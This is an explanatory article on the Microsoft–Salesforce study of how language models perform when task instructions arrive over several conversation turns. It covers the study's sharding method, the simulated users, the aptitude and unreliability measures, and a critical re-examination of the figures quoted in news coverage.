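# Aptitude loss and unreliability in the Microsoft–Salesforce study of multi-turn conversation

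## What did the study test, and how?

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They gave the models the same tasks in two ways, either stated in full in one message or revealed over several. Average performance fell from about 90% with a single message to about 65% with several. The researchers attributed most of the drop to inconsistency. A model's best conversations stayed fairly good, but the gap between its good and bad conversations on the same task more than doubled.

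Philippe Laban and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research wrote the paper with Hiroaki Hayashi and Yingbo Zhou of Salesforce Research. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) posted a first version as a preprint under the same title in May 2025. The technology site The Decoder covered it then in *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds*. The paper received wide coverage only in February 2026, when Windows Central published *Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk* and RBC-Ukraine cited that article on 23 February in *AI chatbots get dumber?* (2026).

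The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, published the paper in 2026 and gave it an Outstanding Paper award. The award appears in the fact sheet of ICLR (2026) and in the prize committee's notice of 23 April, by Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*. ICLR accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions that year, according to the fact sheet. The committee chose two Outstanding Papers and one honorable mention from a longlist of 36 papers. Microsoft calls the same award a "Best Paper Award" on its page for the study's code, *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

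All fifteen models date from 2024 and early 2025. The versions with specific dates range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025). The prize committee discussed the use of "dated models" and judged that the conclusions and method remain relevant to current ones. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team has since retested newer models, from GPT-5 onward, and found an average loss of 33%, compared with 39% in the original study.

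### Random replies and incomplete requests

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. Because of that draw, the same prompt can produce different replies. One setting, the temperature, controls how much chance enters. If the model assigns token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, then at temperature *T* the probability of drawing that token is

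*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens that have probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 90% and 10%, and as the temperature approaches 0, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. In practice, some variation remains even at temperature 0. Laban and colleagues explain that the hardware's limited arithmetic precision slightly shifts the computed values, which sometimes changes which token is most likely. Their main experiment used temperature 1, a common default.

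Random variation in a model's replies can have a larger effect over a long conversation than in a single exchange. The study defines a turn as one user message and the model's reply. The model generates each reply from the whole transcript so far, including its own earlier replies. A one-word difference in the first reply therefore becomes part of the input to every later reply, and two conversations that began with the same message can become very different.

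A request is underspecified when it lacks information that the task requires. "Write me a function that checks an account" is underspecified because it leaves out what to check for. People often write this way. Laban and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Chang, Anderson and Hofman hired people to relay complete instructions to a chatbot through an ordinary chat window. The participants passed on everything in the instruction only 34% of the time.

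Most earlier multi-turn tests of language models were what Laban and colleagues call episodic, meaning that each message sets a subtask that can be graded on its own, even if it relates to earlier messages. The researchers wanted conversations in which no single message is enough to complete the task and the model has to combine information across turns. They also wanted to compare scores on identical tasks given in one message and in many. So they took instructions from existing single-message benchmarks and split them into parts.

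### The six tasks

The benchmarks supplied between 92 and 120 usable instructions for each of six tasks.

| Task | What the model has to produce | Source benchmark | Instructions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | 100 | Right or wrong: passes the test cases |
| Database | A query in the database language SQL | Spider | 107 | Right or wrong: same results as a reference query |
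| Actions | Calls to software tools, such as a music player | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 105 | Right or wrong: equivalent to the reference calls |
| Math | The answer to a school word problem | GSM8K | 103 | Right or wrong: same number as the reference |
| Data-to-Text | A caption for a table | ToTTo | 120 | Graded, 0 to 100 |
| Summary | A summary of twenty documents, with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 92 | Graded, 0 to 100 |

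The first four tasks are binary, so an answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a Database answer, the evaluator runs the model's query and the reference query on a fixed set of databases and requires identical results on all of them, because two different queries can return the same results on a single database by accident. A query or tool call with a syntax error scores 0.

The other two tasks need a graded scale because many captions and summaries are acceptable. Captions receive a BLEU score, an older measure from machine translation that counts how many short runs of words a text shares with reference texts written by people. A language model scores the summaries. It checks how many of the expected points each summary covers and whether the citations lead to the right documents, then combines the two into one score. Even strong models given the full instruction score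 far below 100 on both scales.

Longer summaries tend to score higher on the judge's scale, so the benchmark sets a 300-word limit. The models often exceeded it in multi-turn conversations, so the researchers trimmed long summaries to 300 words before scoring to avoid penalizing models that had stayed within the limit.

None of these tasks is among the hardest used to test models. GSM8K consists of elementary arithmetic word problems, and the LiveCodeBench problems come from its easy and medium levels. But the researchers excluded instructions that were too simple to divide. They left out Spider's easiest category because its queries tended to yield fewer than three pieces, and they kept 45 of HumanEval's 164 programming problems. The resulting tasks contain several separate requirements, and good models mostly get them right when the full instruction comes in a single message.

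### Cutting an instruction into shards

Laban and colleagues call each piece of a divided instruction a shard. In one of their examples, taken from GSM8K, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can build 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

The researchers define the aim of the cutting formally. A complete instruction *q* consists of a primary intent *I* and a set of clarifications *c*<sub>1</sub>, …, *c<sub>m</sub>* which together fix the correct output. A sharded version is a list *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s<sub>k</sub>* with the same intent and the same clarifications, and it has to meet five conditions:

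- It loses no information that the task needs.
- The first shard states the overall intent.
- The remaining shards make sense in any order.
- There are as many shards as possible, each with one piece of information.
- The wording stays close to the original.

A language model (GPT-4o, according to the preprint) does the initial splitting. It first marks non-overlapping segments of the instruction, each carrying one piece of information. If it finds fewer than three, the researchers discard the instruction. The model then rewrites the segment that conveys the overall aim as a short opening shard, and the others as remarks a person might make later in a chat. The original snowball problem ends with its question, which becomes the first shard: "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The second shard mentions the fight with his sister, the third gives the rate of 20 snowballs an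 hour, the fourth gives the target of 60, and the fifth mentions the melting.

This example illustrates the difficulty that the study examines. The first shard gives the model no numbers and doesn't explain that "ready" means 60 snowballs. The second adds nothing relevant to the answer. After the fourth, the model has a rate of 20 an hour and a target of 60, so three hours is the obvious and sensible answer, but the fifth shard makes it wrong.

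Verification comes next. The automated part includes a prompt that asks a language model whether the shards cover everything in the original and, if they do not, what is missing. The main check is a trial run. For each instruction the researchers simulate ten conversations with the original text, ten with all the shards listed in one message, and ten with the same list in shuffled order (apart from the first shard, which stays in place). Writing *P* for the average score over ten runs, they keep the instruction only if

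*P*<sub>listed</sub> ≥ 0.8 × *P*<sub>original</sub>  and  *P*<sub>shuffled</sub> ≥ 0.8 × *P*<sub>original</sub>

A larger loss would suggest that the cutting had dropped some information, or that the shards made sense only in one order.

Finally, two of the paper's authors reviewed every instruction used in the experiment, and could edit, merge, split or reject shards in a web interface built for the purpose. The changes to the snowball problem were small: "He wants 60 snowballs" became "He's trying to get to 60 total". Preparing 100 instructions took about three hours of human work.

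After the trial run, the researchers removed any instruction on which models did much worse with the listed shards than with the original, so a close match between those two conditions in the main experiment is partly a result of selection. The match is still good evidence that the remaining shards contain what the task needs. It is weaker evidence about how well the models cope with rewording in general, because the instructions on which rewording hurt performance most had been removed.

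### A simulated conversation, turn by turn

The study simulated its conversations without human participants. For the four binary tasks, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the full list of shards and the transcript so far, and it chose which shard to reveal next and phrased it conversationally.

The first message always reveals the first shard. After that, the user simulator follows a prompt that describes the user as "inherently lazy", in a hurry and inclined to short answers. It may make typing errors but must not ask questions. It should reveal at most one shard per message, completely and in different words, and never repeat one. It should choose the most basic shard that is relevant at that point. For example, if the assistant asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulator can give the target of 60 even though the shard with his hourly rate comes earlier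 in the list. If the assistant asks something no shard covers, the simulator gives an answer like "I don't know" and reveals no shard that turn.

The simulator's prompt contains no information about whether an earlier answer was right, so the simulated user normally adds the next fact without objecting to a wrong answer. Laban and colleagues noticed rare messages in which the simulator corrected the assistant without being instructed to.

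Before the first turn, the model under test, which the study calls the assistant, receives only the background the task requires, such as a database layout or a list of available tools. The researchers do not tell it that the request will arrive in pieces or that it may ask questions. They wanted to see what the models do by default, reasoning that a real chatbot gets no advance notice of how its user will behave either.

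A classifier, again GPT-4o-mini, then sorts each reply into one of seven types. Laban and colleagues adapted the scheme from a 2024 study of chatbot replies by Herlihy and colleagues, and they illustrate it with a question about how far a dog is from a house. A reply that states 50 meters is an answer attempt. A reply that asks one short question, such as how long the dog ran, is a clarification, and one that asks several questions is an interrogation. A discussion goes through the problem, perhaps with an equation, without answering it or asking anything specific. A hedge gives different answers for different cases, such as 50 meters if the dog started in the house and 100 if it started at the park. The remaining types are a refusal and an empty reply.

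Only answer attempts affect the score. After a response of any of the other six types, the conversation continues to the next turn. When the classifier finds an attempt, an extractor (again GPT-4o-mini) copies the answer word for word and omits any explanation, pleasantries or follow-up question, which could confuse an automatic marker. The task's evaluator then scores the extracted answer.

A conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer, even if some shards are still unrevealed, or when a new turn would begin but the simulator has no shards left.

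A conversation's final score is the highest score that any of its answer attempts received. With *N* shards, the assistant can make up to *N* attempts, whereas a model that receives everything in one message gets only one. On a binary task, the assistant gets full credit if it was right at any point, even if it guessed a shard it had not yet seen or remembered the answer from a benchmark in its training data. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this favors the multi-turn condition, and they take the size of the drop despite this advantage as a sign of how strong the effect is, which seems fair. The rule is also more lenient than real use would be, since a person who sees several different answers often cannot tell which is right.

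The paper includes one full conversation that shows how a score of 0 can arise. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has to calculate the total calories in 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. A normal roll has 600 calories and a normal muffin has 450, and the mini versions have a third as many. The correct total is 200 × 200 + 300 × 150 = 85,000. The classifier labeled all six of the model's replies as answer attempts. The fifth reply has the correct figure for the rolls, 40,000, and the sixth has the correct figure for the muffins, 45,000, but the model never adds them. The extractor took 45,000 from the last reply, so the conversation scored 0.

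Data-to-Text and Summary use a simpler setup, with no language model playing the user. Each user message contains the next batch of material, such as two more documents, and the assistant has to update its text every time. Every reply counts as an answer attempt, and the whole reply counts as the answer. The best-attempt rule still applies, so a conversation's final score can come from a draft the model wrote before it had seen all the documents.

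### How often the simulation went wrong

Three components of this setup are themselves language models, and each can make mistakes that would be counted as failures of the model under test. For example, the simulator might reveal only half a shard, or the extractor might copy the wrong number. The researchers therefore read a sample of finished conversations from the four binary tasks and marked the errors by hand.

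The researchers found that 96.0% of user messages revealed exactly one complete shard, and 98.4% fitted what the assistant had just written. The classifier was right about 95.2% of the replies, and the extractor succeeded on 97.0% of the answer attempts. The researchers also judged that 97.8% of the conversations had no errors serious enough to spoil them as tests. That share was 100% for Actions and Database, and 96% for Code and Math.

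The first four percentages describe single messages or replies, and errors add up over a conversation. If each of five user messages has a 96% chance of being faithful, and errors are independent, nearly one conversation in five contains at least one error. A pass rate of 97.8% is then possible only if most errors do no harm. Laban and colleagues did see harmless errors. Sometimes the simulator corrected its own mistake in a later message, or the extractor failed on a wrong answer and then worked properly on a later one.

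It is not entirely clear how many conversations the researchers read. The number is several hundred in the description of the method, 200 in the appendix on the inspection, and 100 in the caption to the inspection's results. Even 100 would be enough to show that simulator errors account for a small part of the effect at most. Two spoiled conversations in 100 are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and the drop in scores is several times larger than that. The inspection did not address how closely the simulated user resembles a real one.

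### FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED

The main experiment compares three conditions. In FULL, the model receives the original instruction in one message, such as the snowball problem as it appears in GSM8K. In SHARDED, the model receives the instruction through the conversation described above, with at most one shard per turn. FULL is the baseline, and the study's central result is the drop in performance from FULL to SHARDED.

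CONCAT controls for the possibility that a model might do worse on the shards because splitting the original text lost a detail or made the wording clumsy. The model receives all the shards in one message, as a list with one shard per line, and is told to complete the task taking every point into account. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the way the researchers wrote the shards cannot explain its failure.

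The control has one gap, because the user simulator rewords each shard again during a SHARDED conversation, while CONCAT uses the shards as the researchers wrote them. Any performance lost to this second rewording therefore counts toward the multi-turn drop. The manual inspection addresses this gap fairly well, since nearly all the messages examined conveyed their shard completely.

SHARDED also differs from CONCAT in two ways. The information arrives in stages, and the model's earlier replies, including any wrong answers, remain in the transcript between stages. Comparing the three conditions shows only the combined effect of these differences. Laban and colleagues looked for evidence of their separate effects in the conversation logs and in some smaller experiments.

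### Fifteen models, ten runs each

The models come from eight developers. OpenAI has four (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3) and Meta three (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout). Anthropic has Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Google has Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other four are OLMo 2 13B from the research institute AI2, Microsoft's Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Cohere's Command A. The models range from small ones that the researchers ran on their own machines to the strongest commercial ones of spring 2025. The researchers included o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They allowed these two 10,000 tokens per reply and the others 1,000. They left Phi-4 and OLMo 2 out of the Summary task because those models could not take in enough text for it.

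The researchers ran each model on each instruction ten times in each condition to measure how much the results vary when the model, task and condition stay the same. Their claim about unreliability depends on this measurement. The whole experiment cost about $5,000.

Laban and colleagues report more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Multiplying 627 instructions by three conditions, ten runs and fifteen models, then subtracting the Summary runs for the two models not tested on that task, gives roughly 277,000. Only a third of those, about 92,000, are SHARDED conversations. The rest consist of one message and one reply. News reports of an analysis of 200,000 conversations, such as Windows Central's, can easily give the impression that the researchers studied real people's long chats.

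Most of the multi-turn conversations were short. A typical instruction has three to five shards, though Summary has ten. Summary also has the most text, at under 20,000 tokens in total, and most conversations on the other tasks stayed within 8,000, well within what these models can process. Laban and colleagues held the information in each task fixed and varied how many messages it was spread over, and they found the drop in performance even in conversations of two turns. The popular version of the finding, that chatbots get worse the longer one talks to them, claims more than this design can show.

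## Where do the figures 90% and 65% come from?

Both figures come from the introduction to the paper by Laban and colleagues, who put the difference at 25 points. The 2025 preprint contains the same passage. Neither version of the introduction specifies which models the two averages cover, and both refer only generally to the tasks in the experiment.

The detailed results table gives each model's average score on each task and is the same in both versions. Phi-4 and OLMo 2 have no Summary scores, so there are 88 scores for each condition. The table doesn't include an overall average for FULL or SHARDED, but readers can calculate both from its scores.

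### Averages from the full table

The first step is to average the models' scores on each task. In FULL, for instance, the fifteen Code scores add up to 1,081.2, so the average is 72.1. The six task averages, in the order Code, Database, Actions, Math, Data-to-Text and Summary, then give an overall average for each condition:

FULL: (72.1 + 87.6 + 90.0 + 87.1 + 35.5 + 21.9) / 6 = 65.7

SHARDED: (50.6 + 35.6 + 50.8 + 60.4 + 24.2 + 14.0) / 6 = 39.3

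The two averages differ by 26 points, close to the 25-point gap in the introduction. But both are about 25 points lower than the introduction's figures of 90% and 65%.

The two graded tasks pull these averages down a long way. An average of 36 on Data-to-Text reflects how strict the BLEU scale is and doesn't mean that 64% of the captions were wrong. Averaging such scores with success rates gives a number that is hard to interpret. On the four binary tasks, by contrast, a score is simply the percentage of runs that succeeded, which is how most readers would understand "90%" and "65%". The averages for those four tasks are:

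FULL: (72.1 + 87.6 + 90.0 + 87.1) / 4 = 84.2

SHARDED: (50.6 + 35.6 + 50.8 + 60.4) / 4 = 49.4

The models solved about five in six of these tasks when they received the whole instruction at once, and about half when it came in pieces. This 35-point gap is considerably larger than the one in the introduction.

Windows Central attached the 90% to leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and for these the figure is reasonable. GPT-4.1's averages on the four binary tasks are:

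FULL: (96.6 + 93.0 + 94.7 + 91.7) / 4 = 94

SHARDED: (72.6 + 46.0 + 62.9 + 70.7) / 4 = 63

This is fairly close to 90 and 65, but GPT-4.1 is the best case. Its SHARDED average of 63 on these four tasks is the highest of the fifteen models, so none reaches 65. Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from 96 to 53. In FULL, six models average at least 90 on the binary tasks. If the graded tasks are included, none does, and the highest average is Gemini 2.5 Pro's 78.

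A fall from about 90% to about 65% fairly describes GPT-4.1's results on tasks with a right answer, but both figures are too high as averages for all fifteen models.

### A 25-point drop and a 39% drop

A fall from 90 to 65 is a loss of 25 points, or 28% of the starting score (25/90). The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 39%, which is also a relative loss, but Laban and colleagues calculate it separately for each model and task before averaging.

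For each model, they divide the SHARDED score on every task by the FULL score and average the results. GPT-4.1 kept 75% of its FULL score on Code, 49% on Database, 66% on Actions, 77% on Math, 52% on Data-to-Text and 50% on Summary. The average is 61.8%, so its loss is 38.2%. In symbols, the average loss over all models is

*L* = 1 − (1/15) Σ<sub>m</sub> (1/*T<sub>m</sub>*) Σ<sub>t</sub> *P*<sub>SHARDED</sub>(*m*, *t*) / *P*<sub>FULL</sub>(*m*, *t*)

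where *P*(*m*, *t*) is the average score of model *m* on task *t*, and *T<sub>m</sub>* is the number of tasks the model took, which is five for Phi-4 and OLMo 2 and six for the others. The fifteen models kept 61.0% of their FULL scores on average, which gives the 39%.

Relative losses make it easier to combine tasks with different scales. GPT-4.1 lost 47 points on Database and 13 on Summary, about half of its FULL score in each case. But when the starting score is low, a small drop becomes a large relative loss. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 11.6 to 1.6 on Summary, and this ten-point loss enters the average as 86%.

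The overall result hardly depends on this choice of method. Scores fall from 65.7 to 39.3 over all six tasks, a loss of 40%, and from 84.2 to 49.4 over the binary tasks, a loss of 41%. The table therefore supports the 39% figure rather than the 28% that a fall from 90 to 65 would imply.

In the preprint from Laban and colleagues, the drop is 35% in the caption to the first illustration but 39% in the abstract and results section. In the ICLR version, the caption also has 39%.

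Percentage points and relative percentages are easy to confuse when they appear together. The Decoder reported in 2025 that accuracy fell from about 90% to 51%. Subtracting 39 points from 90% gives 51%, but a relative loss of 39% would leave about 55%. The true SHARDED average on the binary tasks happens to be close to 51%.

### How much of the drop comes from rewording

Laban and colleagues report that scores in CONCAT, the control condition with all the shards in one message, averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. (The ratios printed in the table average 95.8%, a difference too small to matter.)

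This result rules out lost information and the researchers' rewording of the original text as the main explanation for the drop. The average score across all six tasks is 65.7 points in FULL, 63.2 in CONCAT and 39.3 in SHARDED. About a tenth of the total drop occurs even when the model receives all the shards at once, and the rest appears only when they are spread over a conversation.

Rewording lowered scores mainly on Code and Database, where the average fell by 6 to 7 points from FULL to CONCAT. On each of the other four tasks, the average changed by less than one point. Three smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B and Claude 3 Haiku, kept only 86% to 92% of their FULL scores, and Laban and colleagues suggest that weaker models cope less well with harmless rephrasing. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Llama 4 Scout kept only 91%.

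At the other extreme, DeepSeek-R1 has a CONCAT average of 103.6% of FULL. The excess over 100% comes entirely from Data-to-Text, where its score rose from 27.0 with the original instruction to 36.7 with the list of shards. It did not do better with the shards on any of the other five tasks.

### Which tasks and models lost most

The overall averages combine very different results. In the following table, the first three columns of numbers are average scores over all the models tested on the task. The next column is the relative loss in average score from FULL to SHARDED, and the last two show which models had the smallest and largest relative losses.

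| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | Loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72 | 66 | 51 | 30% | 16% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 39% (o3) |
| Database | 88 | 81 | 36 | 59% | 47% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 71% (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Actions | 90 | 89 | 51 | 44% | 25% (Llama 3.3 70B) | 75% (OLMo 2 13B) |
| Math | 87 | 86 | 60 | 31% | 18% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 42% (OLMo 2 13B) |
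| Data-to-Text | 36 | 36 | 24 | 32% | 1% gain (Command A) | 51% (GPT-4o) |
| Summary | 22 | 21 | 14 | 36% | 10% (Llama 4 Scout) | 86% (Claude 3 Haiku) |

Scores fell by far the most on the database task. Most models wrote a correct query about nine times in ten when given the full request at once, but only about a third of the time when given it in pieces. Even the least affected model lost nearly half its score.

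Laban and colleagues write that every model did worse on every task. The table has one exception, Command A on Data-to-Text, whose score rose from 27.7 to 27.9. Scores fell in the other 87 comparisons.

A model that does well with complete instructions may not do well in conversation, and on Actions the order is partly reversed. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3, below the 45.5 scored by Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 95.4 to 33.3, while the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku scored 55.9. With about 100 instructions per task, the choice of instructions alone could shift a score by several points, so small differences between models mean little, but the 23-point difference between the two Claude models is too large to explain this way.

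Averaged over the tasks, though, the models kept similar shares of their FULL performance, ranging from 50.5% for OLMo 2 13B to 66.1% for Llama 4 Scout. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.5%. Laban and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to how they define the measure, because weaker models start lower and have less room to fall. That is true of a loss in points, but it is less convincing for a relative loss, which can reach 100% from any starting score. On the four binary tasks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 27 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 43, but both lost roughly 45% of their starting scores.

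### Does performance fall "the longer you talk"?

News reports mostly presented the finding as one about conversation length. Windows Central wrote in its headline that chatbots "get dumber the longer you talk to them", and in its article applied the 65% figure to "lengthier" conversations. RBC-Ukraine wrote of "extended dialogues", and 112.ua, in *Why AI Chatbots Struggle in Long Conversations*, of "long-form dialogues". The Decoder wrote in 2025 that models became less reliable "as conversations get longer and users reveal their requirements step by step". The step-by-step requirements match the experiment, but the claim about length goes beyond it, as does the phrase "when you chat too long" in the headline of The Decoder's 2026 article. The text of that article correctly describes a comparison between split and unsplit instructions.

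Laban and colleagues came closest to comparing short conversations with long ones in a smaller experiment they call gradual sharding. The main experiment did not make that comparison.

Laban and colleagues ran this experiment because revealing one small fact per message could seem unrealistic, or even designed to make the models fail. Real users often leave out only a little. In the preprint, they cite a 2024 study by Herlihy and colleagues, which found minor and severe underspecification equally often in public chat logs. If models failed only when information arrived in tiny pieces, the result would matter much less in practice.

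The researchers took 31 instructions that had eight shards each. GPT-4o merged each instruction's shards into seven, then six, and so on down to two, staying as close as possible to the original wording. The researchers also included a single-shard version, which is the same as CONCAT. Each instruction therefore had eight versions with the same content, intended to differ only in the number of messages needed to convey it. The researchers simulated ten conversations for each of the 248 versions with GPT-4o and ten with GPT-4o-mini, nearly 5,000 in all.

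The appendix's description of the sample is not fully consistent. One sentence mentions eight instructions, but only 31 instructions would fit the total of 248 versions. The appendix also lists Data-to-Text among the sampled tasks, but describes all the instructions for that task as having five shards.

The published results are best-case and worst-case scores, without averages. The best-case score, called aptitude, is the 90th percentile over the ten runs of a task, and the worst-case score is the 10th percentile. Unreliability is the difference between them. Each number below is an average over the instructions, and one-point discrepancies are due to rounding.

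| Shards | GPT-4o: aptitude | worst case | unreliability | GPT-4o-mini: aptitude | worst case | unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 19 | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 49 | 68 | 23 | 45 |
| 3 | 91 | 45 | 46 | 77 | 13 | 65 |
| 4 | 91 | 26 | 65 | 74 | 16 | 58 |
| 5 | 94 | 29 | 65 | 65 | 13 | 53 |
| 6 | 87 | 26 | 62 | 68 | 10 | 59 |
| 7 | 90 | 23 | 68 | 65 | 10 | 56 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 71 | 69 | 13 | 56 |

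Most of the decline occurs when a request goes from one shard to two, each sent in its own message. GPT-4o's worst-case score falls from 81 to 38 and GPT-4o-mini's from 58 to 23, and their best-case scores drop as well. Laban and colleagues conclude that the size of the pieces has no major effect on reliability, and that only giving all the information at once improves it.

For GPT-4o, that conclusion is too strong. Its unreliability rises from 49 at two shards to 65 at four and 71 at eight, while its worst-case score halves from 38 to 19. With only 31 instructions, each unreliability figure could have a standard error of up to about 9 points, so small movements such as the dip at three shards may be chance. The 22-point increase between two and eight shards is less likely to be. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability doesn't rise steadily but peaks at three shards and then stays between 53 and 59,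 though its worst-case score has little room left to fall by then.

The ICLR version includes a caveat missing from the preprint. The researchers chose only instructions with eight shards, so these tasks were more complex than most in the main experiment. When eight requirements arrive in two messages, the first message can still leave a lot out, which Laban and colleagues think may explain why so much of the drop comes at the first split. They expect a more gradual decline with a mix of simple and complex instructions, but such a test would make it hard to separate the effect of splitting from that of complexity.

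The introduction reports a drop in performance "even in two-turn conversations" and, in the same sentence, across all the models. But the two-shard experiment tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024. The other thirteen models probably wouldn't behave very differently.

Even the conversations with eight shards don't test length in the everyday sense, because they contain the same task information as the two-shard versions, cut into smaller pieces. Someone who has chatted for an hour about various subjects has kept adding new information and has probably given some complete instructions. To find out whether that hour does any harm, one would have to give a model the same complete request at the start of a conversation and again near the end, which the study doesn't do. It does include a small translation experiment in which the models received a document over five turns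 and did no worse than with the whole text at once, so extra turns are not harmful in every case.

The amount of text was also modest, because Laban and colleagues did not set out to test how models handle very long inputs. Chroma, a company that makes search databases for AI applications, tested this with 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, for its report *Context Rot*. The models' results became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Long conversations may well cause trouble for that reason, but the fall reported by Laban and colleagues occurred in much shorter ones.

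Some reports also attached the study's percentages to the wrong quantity. RBC-Ukraine wrote that overall task performance decreased by only 15%, directly after reporting a fall from 90% to 65%. The 15% is the loss in aptitude. 112.ua's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Make Twice as Many Errors in Extended Conversations* reported that errors had more than doubled, but the study's 112% increase was in unreliability. The error rate on the binary tasks roughly tripled, from about 16% in FULL to 51% in SHARDED.

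## How are aptitude and unreliability measured, and how much did each change?

On the four binary tasks, the models succeeded in about half of their SHARDED runs. A model could get that average by solving half of the instructions every time and never solving the rest, or by solving every instruction in about half of its runs.

The difference matters to users because asking again doesn't help if a model never solves a certain request. If it solves the request half the time, three fresh attempts, if independent, have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of including at least one correct answer, though the user still has to recognize it. The difference also matters to developers because a model that sometimes gets a request right appears to have the ability already.

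Laban and colleagues repeated every conversation ten times because a single run per instruction can't separate these cases. They summarized each set of ten scores with three numbers.

### The formulas

Suppose a model's *N* runs of one instruction have the scores *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>N</sub>*, each between 0 and 100. The three measures are:

*P* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *S<sub>i</sub>*

*A* = percentile<sub>90</sub>(*S*)

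*U* = percentile<sub>90</sub>(*S*) − percentile<sub>10</sub>(*S*)

*P* is the average performance, *A* the aptitude and *U* the unreliability. The 10th percentile is the worst-case score. Laban and colleagues mention that other cut-offs, such as the 80th percentile for aptitude, would also work. Their "best and worst" runs refer to these percentiles, not the single highest and lowest scores.

To see how the measures work on a graded task, imagine ten captions for the same table with scores of 10, 20, 22, 25, 30, 31, 35, 38, 40 and 50. Their average is 30.1. With only ten values, the 90th percentile lies somewhere between the two highest, and the formula leaves open exactly where. A common convention, the default in the Python library NumPy, puts it a tenth of the way up from the second-highest score to the highest, and treats the low end in the mirror-image way:

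*A* = 40 + 0.1 × (50 − 40) = 41

worst case = 20 − 0.1 × (20 − 10) = 19

*U* = 41 − 19 = 22

A single lucky run has little effect on aptitude. If the best caption had scored 90 instead of 50, aptitude would have risen only from 41 to 45.

On a binary task, every score is 0 or 100, which makes the measures much coarser. If seven of ten runs are right, the average is 70. The two highest scores are both 100 and the two lowest are both 0, so aptitude is 100, the worst case is 0 and unreliability is 100. Aptitude and unreliability are the same for any number of correct runs from two to eight.

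The researchers calculate all three measures separately for each instruction and then average them over the instructions. This order keeps differences in difficulty between instructions from counting as unreliability, which is meant to capture how much luck affects the result of a given instruction. If a model always solved six of ten instructions and never solved the other four, pooling its hundred runs would give a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0. Its unreliability would then be 100, even though repeating any instruction gives the same result every time. Calculated separately for each instruction, its unreliability is 0.

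Average unreliability equals average aptitude minus the average worst-case score, so any two of these numbers determine the third.

Laban and colleagues illustrate the measures with a drawing of a model that scores 95 in its best case and 70 in its worst. Its unreliability is the gap between them, 25 points. If the scores drop to 65 and 40, aptitude falls but unreliability stays at 25. If the best case stays at 95 and the worst drops to 30, aptitude is unchanged but unreliability rises to 65. If the best case drops to 80 and the worst to 40, aptitude falls and unreliability rises to 40.

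### Three ways to fall from 90 to 60

An appendix to the paper describes a hypothetical experiment with ten instructions, each run ten times and scored either 0 or 100. In FULL, the model solves nine instructions in every run and never solves the tenth. Its average score is 90, and so is its aptitude, which is the average of nine scores of 100 and one of 0. Its unreliability is 0 because each instruction gets the same score in every run.

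In SHARDED, the average falls to 60, and Laban and colleagues describe three situations that could produce this. The table shows how many of the ten instructions the model solves in all ten runs, in some, or in none.

| Situation | All runs | Some runs | No runs | *P* | *A* | Worst case | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| SHARDED, loss of aptitude | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
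| SHARDED, loss of reliability | 0 | 9 | 1 | 60 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| SHARDED, loss of both | 3 | 5 | 2 | 60 | 80 | 30 | 50 |

If the model loses only aptitude, it can no longer solve three instructions it used to solve. It still solves the other six every time, so the outcome of any request is as predictable as before.

If the model loses only reliability, it can still solve all nine instructions it solved in FULL, but none of them every time. It succeeds in six of ten runs on three instructions and in seven of ten on the other six, which makes 3 × 6 + 6 × 7 = 60 correct runs out of 100. The best case for each of the nine is still 100, so aptitude stays at 90. The worst case for each is now 0, so unreliability rises to 90.

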